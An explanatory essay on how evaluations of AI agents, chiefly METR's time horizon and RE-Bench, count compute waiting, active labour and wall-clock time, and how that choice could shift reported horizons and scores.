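# Wall-clock time and compute waiting in measurements of AI agents' task horizons

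## The kinds of time an agent evaluation can record

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. It reads instructions, runs commands on a computer, looks at the output and chooses the next command. Organisations that test agents on technical work often state the results in hours. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which measures what AI agents can do, reports a time horizon for each agent on its public page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long humans take to complete it, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR also released RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning engineering tasks with an eight-hour limit. During an hour of machine learning work, the person or agent may be thinking, writing code, or waiting for a computer to finish a job.

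A researcher wants to know whether a change to a training recipe improves a small language model. She spends one hour writing the training script, waits seven hours for the training and evaluation to finish, and reads the result in ten minutes. The task takes eight hours and ten minutes of wall-clock time, but only one hour and ten minutes of her work.

Suppose a task took a worker eight hours and ten minutes of wall-clock time but only an hour and ten minutes of attention. An employer who pays for her attention will care about the second figure. Whoever runs the computing cluster will want to know how many GPUs (the chips on which models train) she occupied, and for how long. All of these are correct measures of the time the task took, and an evaluation that reports "hours" uses one of them.

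### One task, several lengths

Human completion time is the total time a skilled person takes to complete a task. Active labour is the part of the time on a task that the person or agent spends reading, thinking, coding or deciding. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They watched recordings of 50 baselines, which are timed human attempts at a task, and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

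Compute wait is the time during a task when progress has to stop until a training, evaluation or other job finishes. Agent wall-clock time is the total time that passes while the agent does the task, including the time the model takes to generate text and any compute wait.

The table gives illustrative values of each quantity for the researcher and for an agent doing the same task. The run occupies eight GPUs, and the agent finishes the active part in a tenth of the researcher's time.

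| Quantity | Researcher | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Human completion time | 8 h 10 min | the same rating, 8 h 10 min |
| Active labour | 1 h 10 min | 7 min |
| Compute wait | 7 h | 7 h |
| Agent wall-clock time | does not apply | 7 h 7 min |
| GPU-hours during the run | 56 | 56 |
| GPU-hours held from start to finish | 65.3 | 56.9 |
| Token use | none | 200,000 tokens |

The two rows for GPU-hours differ because a GPU can stand reserved while nothing runs on it. One GPU-hour is one GPU for one hour, but evaluators may count the hours in which someone holds the chip or only the hours in which it computes. Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026), in *ComputeWise*, a benchmark of how well research agents use their GPUs, count from the agent's start until it has answered and its last job has ended, on the argument that a reserved GPU costs the same whether it is busy or idle. In one of their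 tasks, three runs by the model Claude Opus 5.5 carried out the same 16 training jobs and all reached supported answers. The fastest held four GPUs for 1.74 hours, or 6.9 GPU-hours. The slowest held them for 3.68 hours, or 14.7. (No physical GPU took part: a simulator replayed recorded training runs to the agents' code at their original pace.)

On real hardware too, jobs can hold GPUs for longer than the GPUs spend computing. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each of four Claude Opus 5.5 agents a node of eight GPUs and let them train a small language model for 104 hours. Jobs held the GPUs for 93% of the available GPU-hours, but utilisation readings showed the GPUs computing for only about 75%.

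Token use, the last row, counts the pieces of text that the agent's model reads and writes. It follows the model's activity and ignores the clock. David Rein, a METR researcher, said in AXRP's episode *47*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, that METR had been giving agents a limit of something like 8 million tokens, and that on longer tasks they took perhaps 10 to 50 actions. A limit of this kind need not run down during a compute wait. The agents that Zhou and colleagues studied spent no tokens between submitting a job and receiving its result. METR also sets a time limit on its runs, and that one does run down. A seven-hour job could therefore use up an agent's hours while leaving nearly all of its tokens unspent. (An agent that keeps waking to check a log file pays in both currencies.)

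The resource that matters most depends on the work. For a 19-hour run on another of their tasks, Pakhomov and colleagues put the cost of tokens at about $2 and the cost of GPU time at about $520. Zhou and colleagues estimate that their agents' inference, the computation that produces the model's text, cost $1,074, while GPU rental cost about $10,800. In METR's original horizon study, inference used more GPU time than the tasks did. Kwa and colleagues used about 2,000 hours on H100 GPUs for the RE-Bench tasks and roughly 50,000 H100-hour equivalents for inference across the whole study. Most of their other tasks were short software tasks, and they counted the computing for those in CPU hours.

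### Waits that block and waits that do not

The researcher may not spend all seven hours waiting. If she uses the first two hours of the run to write code she will need to analyse the result, the job still takes seven hours and the task still takes eight hours and ten minutes, but her active labour rises to three hours and ten minutes and her compute wait falls to five hours. If she spends those two hours on a different project instead, the compute wait for this task is still seven hours, even though she was working for two of them. The length of a job is therefore an upper limit on the wait it causes, and the actual wait depends on how much other work on the task she can do while the job runs.

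A wait blocks all progress when every useful next step depends on the missing result, or when the agent's software does not return control until a command has finished. *IdleSpec* (2026), by researchers at KAIST, Amazon AGI and Together AI, defines "idle time" as the gap between an agent's tool call and the arrival of its output. In their tests on MLE-Bench, a benchmark of machine learning engineering, tool execution took more than 12.5 times as long as reasoning. Within a single attempt, some waits were shorter than one step of reasoning and others were more than ten times as long as one, and the long waits made up most of the total idle time.

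Those researchers then had the model draft possible next plans while a command ran, and stop as soon as the output arrived. The share of MLE-Bench attempts that earned a medal rose by up to 9.1%. An agent can thus turn part of a blocked wait into active labour, although it has to plan before it sees the result.

Some evaluations instruct agents to wait while training runs. The guidelines in *InnovatorBench* (2025), a benchmark of language model research, tell agents not to "be afraid of sleeping during training." Agents are told to call a sleep command for five to ten minutes when training has just begun, then to take several long sleeps until it ends, and to start nothing else on the same GPU. An agent that follows these guidelines will record hours of blocked wait whether or not it had other work to do.

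The system that Zhou and colleagues built instead runs jobs in the background. A command that starts a job returns at once, and the agent can read, plan and launch further jobs until the result arrives, which happens as soon as it exists. Over roughly 416 agent-hours, the agents still spent 87% of the time waiting on jobs and about 9% reasoning or running tool calls (3.6% on reasoning alone). The likely reason is that the GPUs were already full, since less than 1% of the GPU-hours were idle because an agent had yet to assign work. Running jobs in the background kept the hardware occupied but did not give the agents enough other work to fill the hours that training takes.

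That 87% is close to the invented example, where the researcher waits for 86% of the task. The 87% figure comes from one campaign of one kind of research, so it shows that such a split can occur in practice but is little evidence of how common it is.

### The experiment cycle and feedback latency

Research rarely consists of a single run. An experiment cycle is one round of choosing an experiment, implementing it, running it and interpreting the result, and the last step of one round feeds the first step of the next. Zhou and colleagues write the round down formally. At step *t* the agent proposes a recipe *r*ₜ in the light of everything tried so far. Executing the recipe yields a trained model *M*ₜ, and evaluating that model on a set of benchmarks yields its scores. The delay before the agent learns anything about its idea is then

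τ(feedback) = τ(execution of *r*ₜ) + τ(evaluation of *M*ₜ).

Feedback latency is the time between trying a change and learning how well it did. In their campaign, a reinforcement learning job took a median of 1.6 hours and a full evaluation 26 minutes, so the latency was about two hours. The median turn of agent work between these jobs and evaluations lasted four seconds.

In the researcher's task, the latency is seven hours and the whole cycle takes eight hours and ten minutes. If she worked twice as fast at the keyboard, the cycle would take seven hours and 35 minutes. If she worked at her original pace but the run took one minute, the cycle would take 71 minutes.

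Latency can be shorter than the job. In the 19-hour run that Pakhomov and colleagues priced, Claude Opus 5.5 compared nine optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's weights during training. It trained with each one to the end, which took between 68 and 142 minutes per optimizer. To be adopted, an optimizer had to train fast enough and reach a lower loss than the baseline. Someone watching the logs could have ruled out eight of the nine within their first half hour of training.

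Latency also doesn't determine how often results arrive. An agent running four staggered experiments may get a result every half hour, even though each experiment takes two hours. But it can't use the first result to design the experiments that are already running, and adding more GPUs doesn't remove this disadvantage of long latency.

### A time horizon is not a running time

A time horizon expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a human expert needs to complete it. The time the AI spends is a separate quantity, so a five-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work alone for five hours. METR rejects this common misreading in its FAQ. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR nine months after the original study, made the same correction and described the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate.

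METR gives only a rough estimate of agents' speed, which is typically several times that of humans on tasks the agents complete successfully. It does not publish exact times because they vary greatly with the company serving the model and the agent's set-up. An agent with a five-hour horizon might well finish a five-hour task in an hour or two, then fail the same task on the next attempt.

Running time can be a measure in its own right. Anthropic tracks the time that elapses in each turn between when its coding agent, Claude Code, starts working and when it stops. The median turn lasts around 45 seconds, according to a passage from Anthropic reproduced in the newsletter Latent Space. In the same passage, Anthropic notes that METR's figure of about five hours refers to task difficulty. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things on different work.

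However, turn length also depends on how the agent waits. The researcher's task could be recorded as one turn of seven hours if the agent stays inside the command until training ends, or as two turns of a few minutes if it submits the job, stops, and resumes when the result arrives. Anthropic calls turn duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy.

METR says agents are faster because they take fewer actions, often write code in one go where a person would iterate, look fewer things up, and in many cases produce code faster. These all reduce active labour, but they don't make a training run finish sooner. The agent in the table does the active part ten times as fast as the researcher but completes the task only 1.15 times as fast, because both wait the same seven hours. "Several times faster" may be a fair description of METR's tasks as a whole and still be badly wrong for a task with such a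 long wait, unless the agent finds a way to shorten the run itself.

Kwa's phrase "serial human labour" has the same problem. An agent that succeeds at the researcher's task replaces an hour and ten minutes of her labour, but the task's completion time is eight hours and ten minutes. The size of this gap in METR's results depends on how much waiting the human times behind its task ratings include.

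## How METR's time horizon treats waiting

An agent's running time is not used to calculate its time horizon, but waiting can still affect the horizon by lengthening the time humans take to complete the tasks or by changing how often agents succeed.

### From human times to a horizon

In the original study, Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a METR suite covering software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. They take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven more. METR staff wrote the other 66, the "software atomic actions" (SWAA), which are single steps such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. These take between one and 30 seconds. (The counts vary a little within the paper, which in places gives 169 tasks in all and six from RE-Bench.)

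METR rated the HCAST tasks by timing hired professionals, who had about five years of experience on average. The professionals worked in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. They made 558 attempts across HCAST and RE-Bench, of which 286 succeeded.

METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful completion times. If one person succeeds in four hours and another in 16, the geometric mean is the square root of 4 × 16, or eight hours, while the ordinary average is ten. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicted agents' performance better. For 21 HCAST tasks with no usable baseline, researchers estimated the time using informal test runs and similar tasks that people had completed. The RE-Bench tasks are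 all rated at eight hours, their time limit.

Each agent attempted each task about eight times (METR now uses six attempts). A program scores every attempt, and METR turns the score into a success or a failure. On HCAST, an agent succeeds if it reaches the same target score that the human baseliners were trying to reach. METR then fits a curve to each agent's results:

p = σ((log h − log t) · β)

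Here *p* is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task, *t* is the task's length rating, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β describes how sharply the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR knows *t* before the fit and chooses the *h* and β that best match the agent's record of successes and failures. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When *t* equals *h*, the difference between their logarithms is zero and σ(0) is 0.5, which is why *h* is the 50% horizon.

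The formula is easier to use in terms of odds. With natural logarithms, it is the same as

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

Using another base for the logarithm would only rescale β. An agent with a two-hour horizon and β = 1 has 2-to-1 odds of success (67%) on a one-hour task and 1-to-4 odds (20%) on an eight-hour task. A β of 1 is reasonable for a real agent because it implies that the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

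### What the human time includes

How waiting affects *h* depends first on whether *t* includes it. Kwa and colleagues describe no step that subtracts compute wait from a baseline. They write that they recorded the duration of people's attempts, and one graph's caption gives task length in "human expert clock-time". Both suggest that *t* is clock time, including any waiting.

The way METR timed its shortest tasks supports this reading. Its usual set-up adds an overhead of seconds to tens of seconds, which would badly distort the timing of a two-second task. So METR built a separate web application for SWAA, with a timer that starts after the person has read the general instructions and stops when they choose an answer. Kwa and colleagues explain this adjustment in some detail, so they would probably have mentioned it if METR had also stopped the clock during training runs, which can take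 up far more of a task.

Kwa and colleagues reviewed 50 recorded baselines but do not report what share of the time people spent waiting. Either there was little waiting in the recordings or the reviewers did not label it. They did find that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to do port forwarding. People also spent time reading instructions. That time stayed in the ratings, and Kwa and colleagues warn that it makes the ratings of short tasks hard to interpret.

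METR used real-time coordination as one of the features for scoring how messy a task is. Under its definition, monitoring a training run does not count as real-time coordination unless the task requires the agent to do several runs in parallel. The definition concerns difficulty and leaves open how to count the hours a run takes.

METR also has a guide for outside contributors who build tasks. In *Desiderata*, the page on what makes a good task, METR asks for tasks that take a professional at least six hours, and some that take more than 20. For coding tasks, the estimate should be for a decent engineer who knows the language and the tools but not the particular codebase. METR also asks contributors to estimate the time and cost for a human to do the task (*Specification*) and to provide a progress log from the person who tests it (*Documentation*). None of these pages has a rule about whether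 to count time spent waiting for a job.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that nobody completed a successful baseline of the contributor's task, so METR's time estimate rested mainly on the number of hours a tester reported. The contributor had recruited this tester, and both earned more if the number was higher. The contributor vouches for the tester's honesty but is uneasy about the incentive, and points out that METR's data gives 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 hours for the hard one. The account does not mention waiting, but a tester who followed only the published guide would have had no reason to deduct the hours when a job was running, and a financial reason to include them.

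METR researchers have also described the horizon in ways that fit labour better than clock time. Thomas Kwa, for example, used the phrase "serial human labour". David Rein told AXRP that one intuition behind task length is the number of actions a task requires. A seven-hour wait adds no actions, or perhaps a single command to sleep. But Rein also said METR had found it hard to turn the number of actions into a usable measure. These remarks show what METR would like the horizon to capture, but they are not evidence that anyone removed the waits from the human times.

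*t* is most likely elapsed time, including any waiting. This is an inference from what METR describes and what it omits. METR may have told its baseliners to pause the clock during long jobs, and that instruction may be unpublished or may appear in the separate HCAST paper, which Kwa and colleagues cite for further details.

### How waiting can raise or lower the result

Suppose that two tasks each have a rating of eight hours. Task A consists of eight hours of labour. Task B consists of one hour of labour and seven hours of waiting for a training run. Suppose also that only the labour makes a task difficult for agents, and that an agent has a horizon of two hours when task length is measured in labour, with β = 1. Its chances of success are then

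- task A: 2 / (2 + 8) = 20%
- task B: 2 / (2 + 1) = 67%

If an evaluation contains equal numbers of the two kinds of task, the agent succeeds 43% of the time. An evaluator who uses clock time knows only that the agent succeeds at 43% of eight-hour tasks. Solving h / (h + 8) = 0.433 gives a horizon of about 6.1 hours, which is three times the same agent's labour horizon.

The size of the increase depends on how many tasks are like B.

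| Share of tasks like B | Agent's success rate | Horizon in clock time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 2.0 h |
| 10% | 25% | 2.6 h |
| 25% | 32% | 3.7 h |
| 50% | 43% | 6.1 h |
| 100% | 67% | 16 h |

METR's real calculation uses tasks of many lengths, which would reduce the effect. Suppose the evaluation also has one-hour tasks with no waiting, on which the agent succeeds 67% of the time. A curve through this point and the 43% at eight hours has a horizon of 4.5 hours. The curve also falls less steeply, with a β of 0.46, because clock time now predicts less well which tasks are hard.

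The increase does not depend on the logistic curve either. Toby Ord has analysed METR's data with a different model, which Rein discussed on AXRP. In this model the agent has a constant chance of making a fatal error for each unit of time that the task takes a human. Its success rate is then 2^(−t/h), which gives 6% on task A and 71% on task B if only labour exposes the agent to error. With equal numbers of each, the horizon in clock time comes out at 5.8 hours. (Rein said that METR had tried several curves and that the logistic one fitted better.)

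The example does assume that waiting is harmless. This is plausible when the agent only has to start a job correctly and come back for the result. The assumption fails when a job is so long that a mistake wastes a lot of time.

Suppose that task B requires the agent to choose three settings before training, that it has an even chance of getting each one right, and that it can't tell whether they were right until the run finishes. If a run took one minute, the agent could correct its mistakes and try again until it succeeded. But if a run takes seven hours and there is time for only one, the agent has to get all three settings right at the first attempt, which it does 12.5% of the time. Averaging this with its 20% on task A gives a success rate of 16% and a clock-time horizon of 1.6 hours, so waiting has now lowered the result below two hours. In this example, clock time overstates the agent's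 labour horizon if its success rate on task B is above 20%, and understates it if the rate is lower.

People also make mistakes that take hours to fix. Someone who chooses the wrong settings for task B needs a second run and finishes after 15 hours or more. Counting that time would raise the task's rating to reflect some of the extra difficulty. But METR paid its baseliners for up to eight hours per task, and the HCAST contributor says attempts were effectively cut off at that point. Only people who chose the right settings the first time would have a successful baseline, so the rating would stay at eight hours.

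Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that using only successful attempts makes ratings too short, especially for longer tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeed. A long wait makes this bias worse because a single mistake can push a person past the time limit. If nobody finishes in time, researchers have to estimate the task's length.

The bonus for speed can also increase the share of a task's rated time that is spent waiting. It gives people a reason to write code quickly, and perhaps to test an idea on a smaller model first, but they cannot shorten a run that the task requires.

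### Clock time, active labour and the critical path

An evaluator could rate a task by its clock time, by its active labour, or by the length of its critical path. The critical path is the longest chain of steps in which each step has to wait for the one before. Its length is the shortest time the task could take with a given method and hardware, however many people helped.

The three can all differ. In the version of the researcher's task that includes two hours of writing analysis code, the writing is not on the critical path, because she can do it while the model trains.

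| How she does the task | Clock time | Active labour | Critical path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the analysis code during the run | 8 h 10 min | 3 h 10 min | 8 h 10 min |
| Writes the analysis code before the run | 10 h 10 min | 3 h 10 min | 8 h 10 min |
| Writes it during the run, on GPUs twice as fast | 4 h 40 min | 3 h 10 min | 4 h 40 min |

Clock time is the easiest to measure, since it needs only a timer and no judgement about what counts as work. It also shows when a result will be ready. But it changes with the hardware, even when the task's difficulty doesn't. Faster GPUs cut the researcher's clock time by three and a half hours, but she still has to make the same decisions.

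Long waits can also hide differences in how fast people work. When Kwa and colleagues timed work on issues from one of METR's code repositories, a maintainer resolved one issue in five minutes, while a contractor took 81. If the work had also required a seven-hour run, the contractor would have taken only 1.2 times as long as the maintainer, rather than 16 times.

The problem is greater for longer tasks. In its forecasts, METR counts a month as 167 hours because people cannot work day and night. (The HCAST contributor at first thought a month meant all of its roughly 730 hours.) But a training run continues overnight, so a seven-day run takes 168 hours. If tasks are rated by clock time, a person who starts that run and returns a week later to read the result has done a one-month task.

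Active labour avoids this. It is the natural choice for comparing an agent with a worker's wages, and it fits the idea of a horizon as the amount of human labour an agent can replace. But measuring it takes a lot of work, because somebody has to go through the recordings and decide things such as whether a person watching a loss curve is working or waiting. METR's review covered 50 baselines out of several hundred. Active labour is also a bad guide to difficulty when mistakes have serious consequences. Task B has one hour of active labour, which predicts that the agent succeeds 67% of the time, even in the version with three settings, where it succeeds only 12.5% of the time.

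The critical path is the best measure of how soon a project could finish. It includes unavoidable waits and excludes work that can be done during them. It also comes close to what METR means by a long task. METR explains that solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems is not a 1,000-hour task, because many people could divide them up. For METR, a typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

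The critical path is a problematic measure because it depends on the method. A researcher who tries an idea on a small model before training the large one has a different path from one who starts with the large model. The path's total time also doesn't show how much of it is labour. Converting a horizon into research speed requires separate figures for the labour and the waiting on the path.

For predicting whether an agent will succeed, I would not expect any of these ratings to be enough alone.

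An evaluator could record the labour, the length of each run and the number of full runs that fit within the time limit, and then test which best explains the agents' failures.

### How far waiting could move the published figures

A task's rating in clock time is also an upper limit on the waiting in a typical successful attempt. The 66 SWAA tasks take at most 30 seconds, so they can include almost no waiting. One HCAST task involves fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation. People may well have to run the simulation to check their work, but the whole task is rated at nine minutes. Hours of waiting can occur only in tasks rated at hours, and are most likely in machine learning tasks.

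METR also prefers tasks that need little computing power and can run on one virtual machine, which discourages long jobs. It gives training a 10-billion-parameter language model from scratch as an example of an impractical task, and suggests adapting an existing model of that size to run on consumer hardware instead. It allows exceptions for especially good tasks, and expects some tasks in machine learning and cybersecurity to need a more complicated set-up. The eight-hour limit on baselines also makes it harder to include runs that take days.

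It therefore seems unlikely that half of METR's long tasks resemble task B. One in ten seems more plausible, and in the example that share raises a two-hour horizon to 2.6 hours. The RE-Bench tasks seem the most likely to involve long training jobs, but there are only seven of them. Kwa and colleagues include removing them in a set of checks that left the results largely unchanged.

Waiting affects the long-run trend even less. If waiting made every rating longer by the same factor, it would make every horizon longer by that factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. If that factor grew with task length, the doubling time would change, but only modestly, because the original study covers a very wide range of horizons. Horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025, which is 11.7 doublings. If waiting had doubled the ratings of tasks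 around o3's horizon and had no effect on the shortest tasks, there would have been 10.7 doublings in terms of labour, and the doubling time would be about 226 days instead of the 207 that Kwa and colleagues report. In his later post for METR, Thomas Kwa similarly argues that even an error that grows with task length would not change the doubling time much, because the ratings span a factor of about 10,000.

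Waiting could distort recent changes in the trend more. A time horizon that rises from one hour to eight has doubled three times. If half of the eight-hour rating is waiting and the one-hour rating has none, labour rises from one hour to four, which is two doublings, so the doubling time in labour is 50% longer. Kwa reports a related concern from his colleague Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025. Unrecorded waiting would be one source of such an error.

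Errors in the longest ratings seem to have had little influence so far. When the HCAST contributor reproduced METR's analysis without the tasks whose lengths were estimated, the forecasts hardly changed. The contributor tentatively suggests that METR was good at correcting its estimates, that agents never succeeded at most of those tasks, or both. If agents fail a task consistently, its exact rating matters little under METR's formula. With β = 1, an agent with a one-hour horizon should succeed 9% of the time if a task's true length is 10 hours and 5% if it is 18, so a run of failures is unsurprising either way. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the predictions are further apart, at 55% and 40%. As agents improve, their measured horizons therefore depend more on the ratings of long tasks, which METR knows least about and which could include the most waiting.

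METR has since moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, which also has limits. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. That was still the latest entry in the page's update log in August 2026. To measure a 16-hour horizon well, METR needs many tasks of about that length at which the agent succeeds about half the time. With only a few such tasks, the estimate would depend a good deal on whether one of them included an overnight training run.

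The published error bars are too wide to reveal the problem. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR gives a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A horizon three times the estimate would fall inside that interval, and one a third as long would fall just below it.

 

The upper end of the interval is 4.2 times the estimate, and the estimate is 2.7 times the lower end. METR calculates the interval by resampling its tasks and the agents' attempts, but it keeps each task's rating fixed. If the ratings of many long tasks include waiting, the estimate and both ends of the interval move together. METR has screen recordings of its baseliners, so it could check this by measuring how much of their time on the longer tasks they spent waiting.

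## How RE-Bench's fixed time budget treats waiting

RE-Bench can reward speed, unlike METR's time horizon. Its fixed time budget limits the elapsed time a person or agent has to reach the best score they can. A slower agent gets less done before the limit, which may lower its score.

### The best score within the limit

An HCAST task ends when the person reaches a target score, but RE-Bench has no target. Kwa and colleagues explain that METR gave the RE-Bench baseliners eight hours and told them to get the highest score they could. Somebody with a good solution after three hours could spend the other five improving it.

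Every RE-Bench task lasts eight hours, so a long job affects the score but not the task's length. A seven-hour training run, for example, leaves one hour for everything else.

METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) describes the scoring scale. The working solution that everyone starts from scores 0, and a reference solution, on which an expert spent much longer than eight hours, scores 1. Some tasks use the logarithm of a running time. Suppose the starting program takes eight seconds and the reference takes one. A program that takes two seconds has achieved two of the three halvings needed to match the reference, so it would score 0.67 if METR scales the logarithm linearly.

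METR collected 71 eight-hour runs from 61 people with professional machine learning experience. Their average score after eight hours was 0.64. METR had also asked them to reach a good score within the first two hours, and it acknowledges that pursuing both goals may have hurt their results at both two and eight hours. The two-hour goal also discourages long jobs, because someone who starts a four-hour training run in the first half hour may have no results when the two hours are up.

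### Whether jobs use up the budget

RE-Bench's time budget includes the time an agent spends generating text. METR notes that results depend on how fast the company hosting the model can generate text, which would not be the case if the clock stopped during generation.

The time budget also includes the time the agent's programs spend running. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) considers whether R1, which reasons at length before acting, scored badly because it was slow. METR thought it had not, because R1 divided its time between generating text and executing commands much as other models did. That comparison makes sense only if both kinds of time count against the same budget. METR also used the faster DeepSeek-V3 to give feedback on R1's work, because the runs had a time limit and giving feedback was easy.

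A person's training runs almost certainly used up the budget too, but this is an inference from less direct evidence. People worked in nearly the same computing environment as the agents. Kwa and colleagues describe a fixed eight-hour limit and don't mention pausing it for long jobs. They also refer to runs of seven to nine hours, so METR can't have enforced the limit to the minute.

Agents on RE-Bench can run a command that returns their current score. It is unclear from METR's reports whether the clock stops while the command measures a solution, which could matter on some tasks. If it does stop, scoring uses none of the agent's time budget, but the training run that produced the scored model still counts against it.

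### The seven tasks and their trials

Kwa and colleagues list what each task requires and how METR scores it. They give no running times, so the table's last column and row order are inferences from the task descriptions.

| Task | What to do | What METR scores | Likely length of one trial (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimize a Kernel | Write GPU code that computes running totals over a long list | Log of the time taken on 10¹¹ random inputs | Seconds |
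| Optimize LLM Foundry | Speed up a fine-tuning script without changing its behaviour | Log of the time taken to fine-tune a model on 1,000 examples | Minutes or less |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model with a scrambled table of word representations | log(loss − 1.5) on web text | Minutes |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Write prompts and software that help GPT-3.5 solve programming problems in Rust | Share of 175 unseen problems solved | Minutes to tens of minutes |
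| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn the small version of GPT-2 into a chatbot | Win rate against two other versions of GPT-2, with Llama-3 8B as judge | Tens of minutes |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Predict the best model size and number of training steps for a large run, using only much smaller runs | Loss with the submitted settings, plus the error in the predicted loss | Minutes for one run, perhaps hours for a full set |
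| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a text-prediction model without operations such as division | log(loss − 1.5) on web text | Tens of minutes to hours |

The kernel task probably has the shortest wait per trial, because each trial only involves compiling a short program and running it once over a list of numbers. On this task and on LLM Foundry, success also shortens the wait, because the person is trying to speed up the code being timed.

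The middle of the order is less certain. Fix Embedding might need only a quick evaluation after each repair, or some retraining as well. The Rust task involves no training, but GPT-3.5 has to write a program for every problem in a trial. How long this takes depends on how many requests the model can handle at once.

In the scaling-law task, each experimental run may use less than 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, which would take about 100 seconds on a GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second. But measuring how loss changes with model size takes several runs. Twenty runs at the cap would take about 33 minutes, and this could stretch to hours because small models often use a GPU inefficiently. The large run to be predicted has a budget of 5 × 10¹⁷ operations and would take about 83 minutes at the same speed. Since the rules forbid runs of that size, nobody can test their answer before submitting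 it.

On the training tasks, people can also choose the length of a trial. Someone building the restricted model could train each design for five minutes, compare the early losses, and then spend two hours, a quarter of the time budget, training the best one. Such short trials may lead them to choose the wrong design. METR counts efficient use of compute among the skills the benchmark tests, and that skill includes deciding which runs are worth waiting for.

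### How many trials fit in a budget

A trial here is one experiment cycle. Let *B* be the time budget, *a* the working time per trial and *e* the feedback latency. If trials run one after another and nobody does useful work during the wait, *N* trials take *N*(*a* + *e*). Setting this equal to the budget gives

N = B / (a + e)

The budget is 480 minutes. As a made-up example, suppose a person needs 30 minutes of work per trial and an agent needs two minutes.

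| Feedback latency | Human trials | Agent trials | Agent trials per human trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 16 | 229 | 14.3 |
| 10 minutes | 12 | 40 | 3.3 |
| 26 minutes | 8.6 | 17 | 2.0 |
| 60 minutes | 5.3 | 7.7 | 1.5 |

The agent works 15 times as fast as the person in every row. With a six-second evaluation, it gets nearly the full benefit of that speed. With a 60-minute evaluation, it gets about eight trials to the person's five, or seven if only finished trials count. Making the agent faster would barely help, because even an agent that needed no working time would be limited to eight trials.

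More trials can make up for worse ideas, though they don't guarantee a better score. Suppose each trial independently has a 10% chance of producing an excellent solution for the person and a 2% chance for the agent. The chance of at least one success in *N* trials is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is the chance per trial. With the six-second evaluation, the person succeeds 81% of the time and the agent 99%. When the evaluation takes 60 minutes, the person gets five trials and succeeds 41% of the time, while the agent gets eight and succeeds only 15% of the time, even though its chance per trial is still 2%.

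(Real trials are not independent. A person learns from each result, and an agent may repeat the same mistake 200 times.)

The formula also holds only if waits block all progress. If the person prepares the next trial during the current 60-minute job, the first job starts after half an hour and a result arrives every hour from then on, giving seven results within the budget. The agent also gets seven, because its eighth would arrive two minutes late. Working during the wait therefore removes the agent's advantage, but the person has to design each new trial before seeing the previous result.

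Extra hardware restores some of the agent's advantage. If four jobs can run at once, the person finishes 14 trials because each takes half an hour to prepare. The agent can keep four jobs running and finishes 28.

How fast the hosting company runs the model matters most when trials are short. If slower text generation raises the agent's working time per trial from two minutes to four, the number of six-second trials that fit in the budget falls from 229 to 117, while the number of 60-minute trials falls only from 7.7 to 7.5. METR's warning about hosting speed therefore applies much more to the kernel task than to the training tasks.

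### Splitting the budget into short attempts

METR often splits an agent's time budget across *k* separate attempts and keeps the one with the best score, a method called best-of-k. To measure DeepSeek-V3 with a one-hour budget, METR launched two half-hour runs on each task and took the better result. A two-hour budget allowed four runs and a four-hour budget eight. At the same rate, an eight-hour budget would allow 16. METR chose half an hour after a little experimentation and after looking at how other models did with different run lengths. For o1, it used two-hour runs.

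An eight-hour budget is then a sum of running times. Sixteen half-hour runs could happen at the same time on 16 machines and finish in half an hour, and the score would be the same as if they had happened one after another.

Splitting the budget has little effect on quick trials but a severe effect on slow ones. The next table shows how many trials the agent finishes when it spends two minutes working on each and METR divides 480 minutes in three different ways.

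| Division of the budget | 6-second evaluation | 20-minute evaluation | 60-minute evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 runs of 30 minutes | 224 | 16 | 0 |
| 4 runs of 2 hours | 228 | 20 | 4 |
| 1 run of 8 hours | 228 | 21 | 7 |

With half-hour runs, an agent can't finish even one 60-minute job, however large the total budget is. It has to find a method with shorter trials or submit something it has not tested fully. There is a further loss that the counts in the 20-minute column don't show. Sixteen half-hour runs produce 16 separate first attempts, while a single eight-hour run allows 21 trials in sequence, so the agent can use what it learned from earlier trials in each new one.

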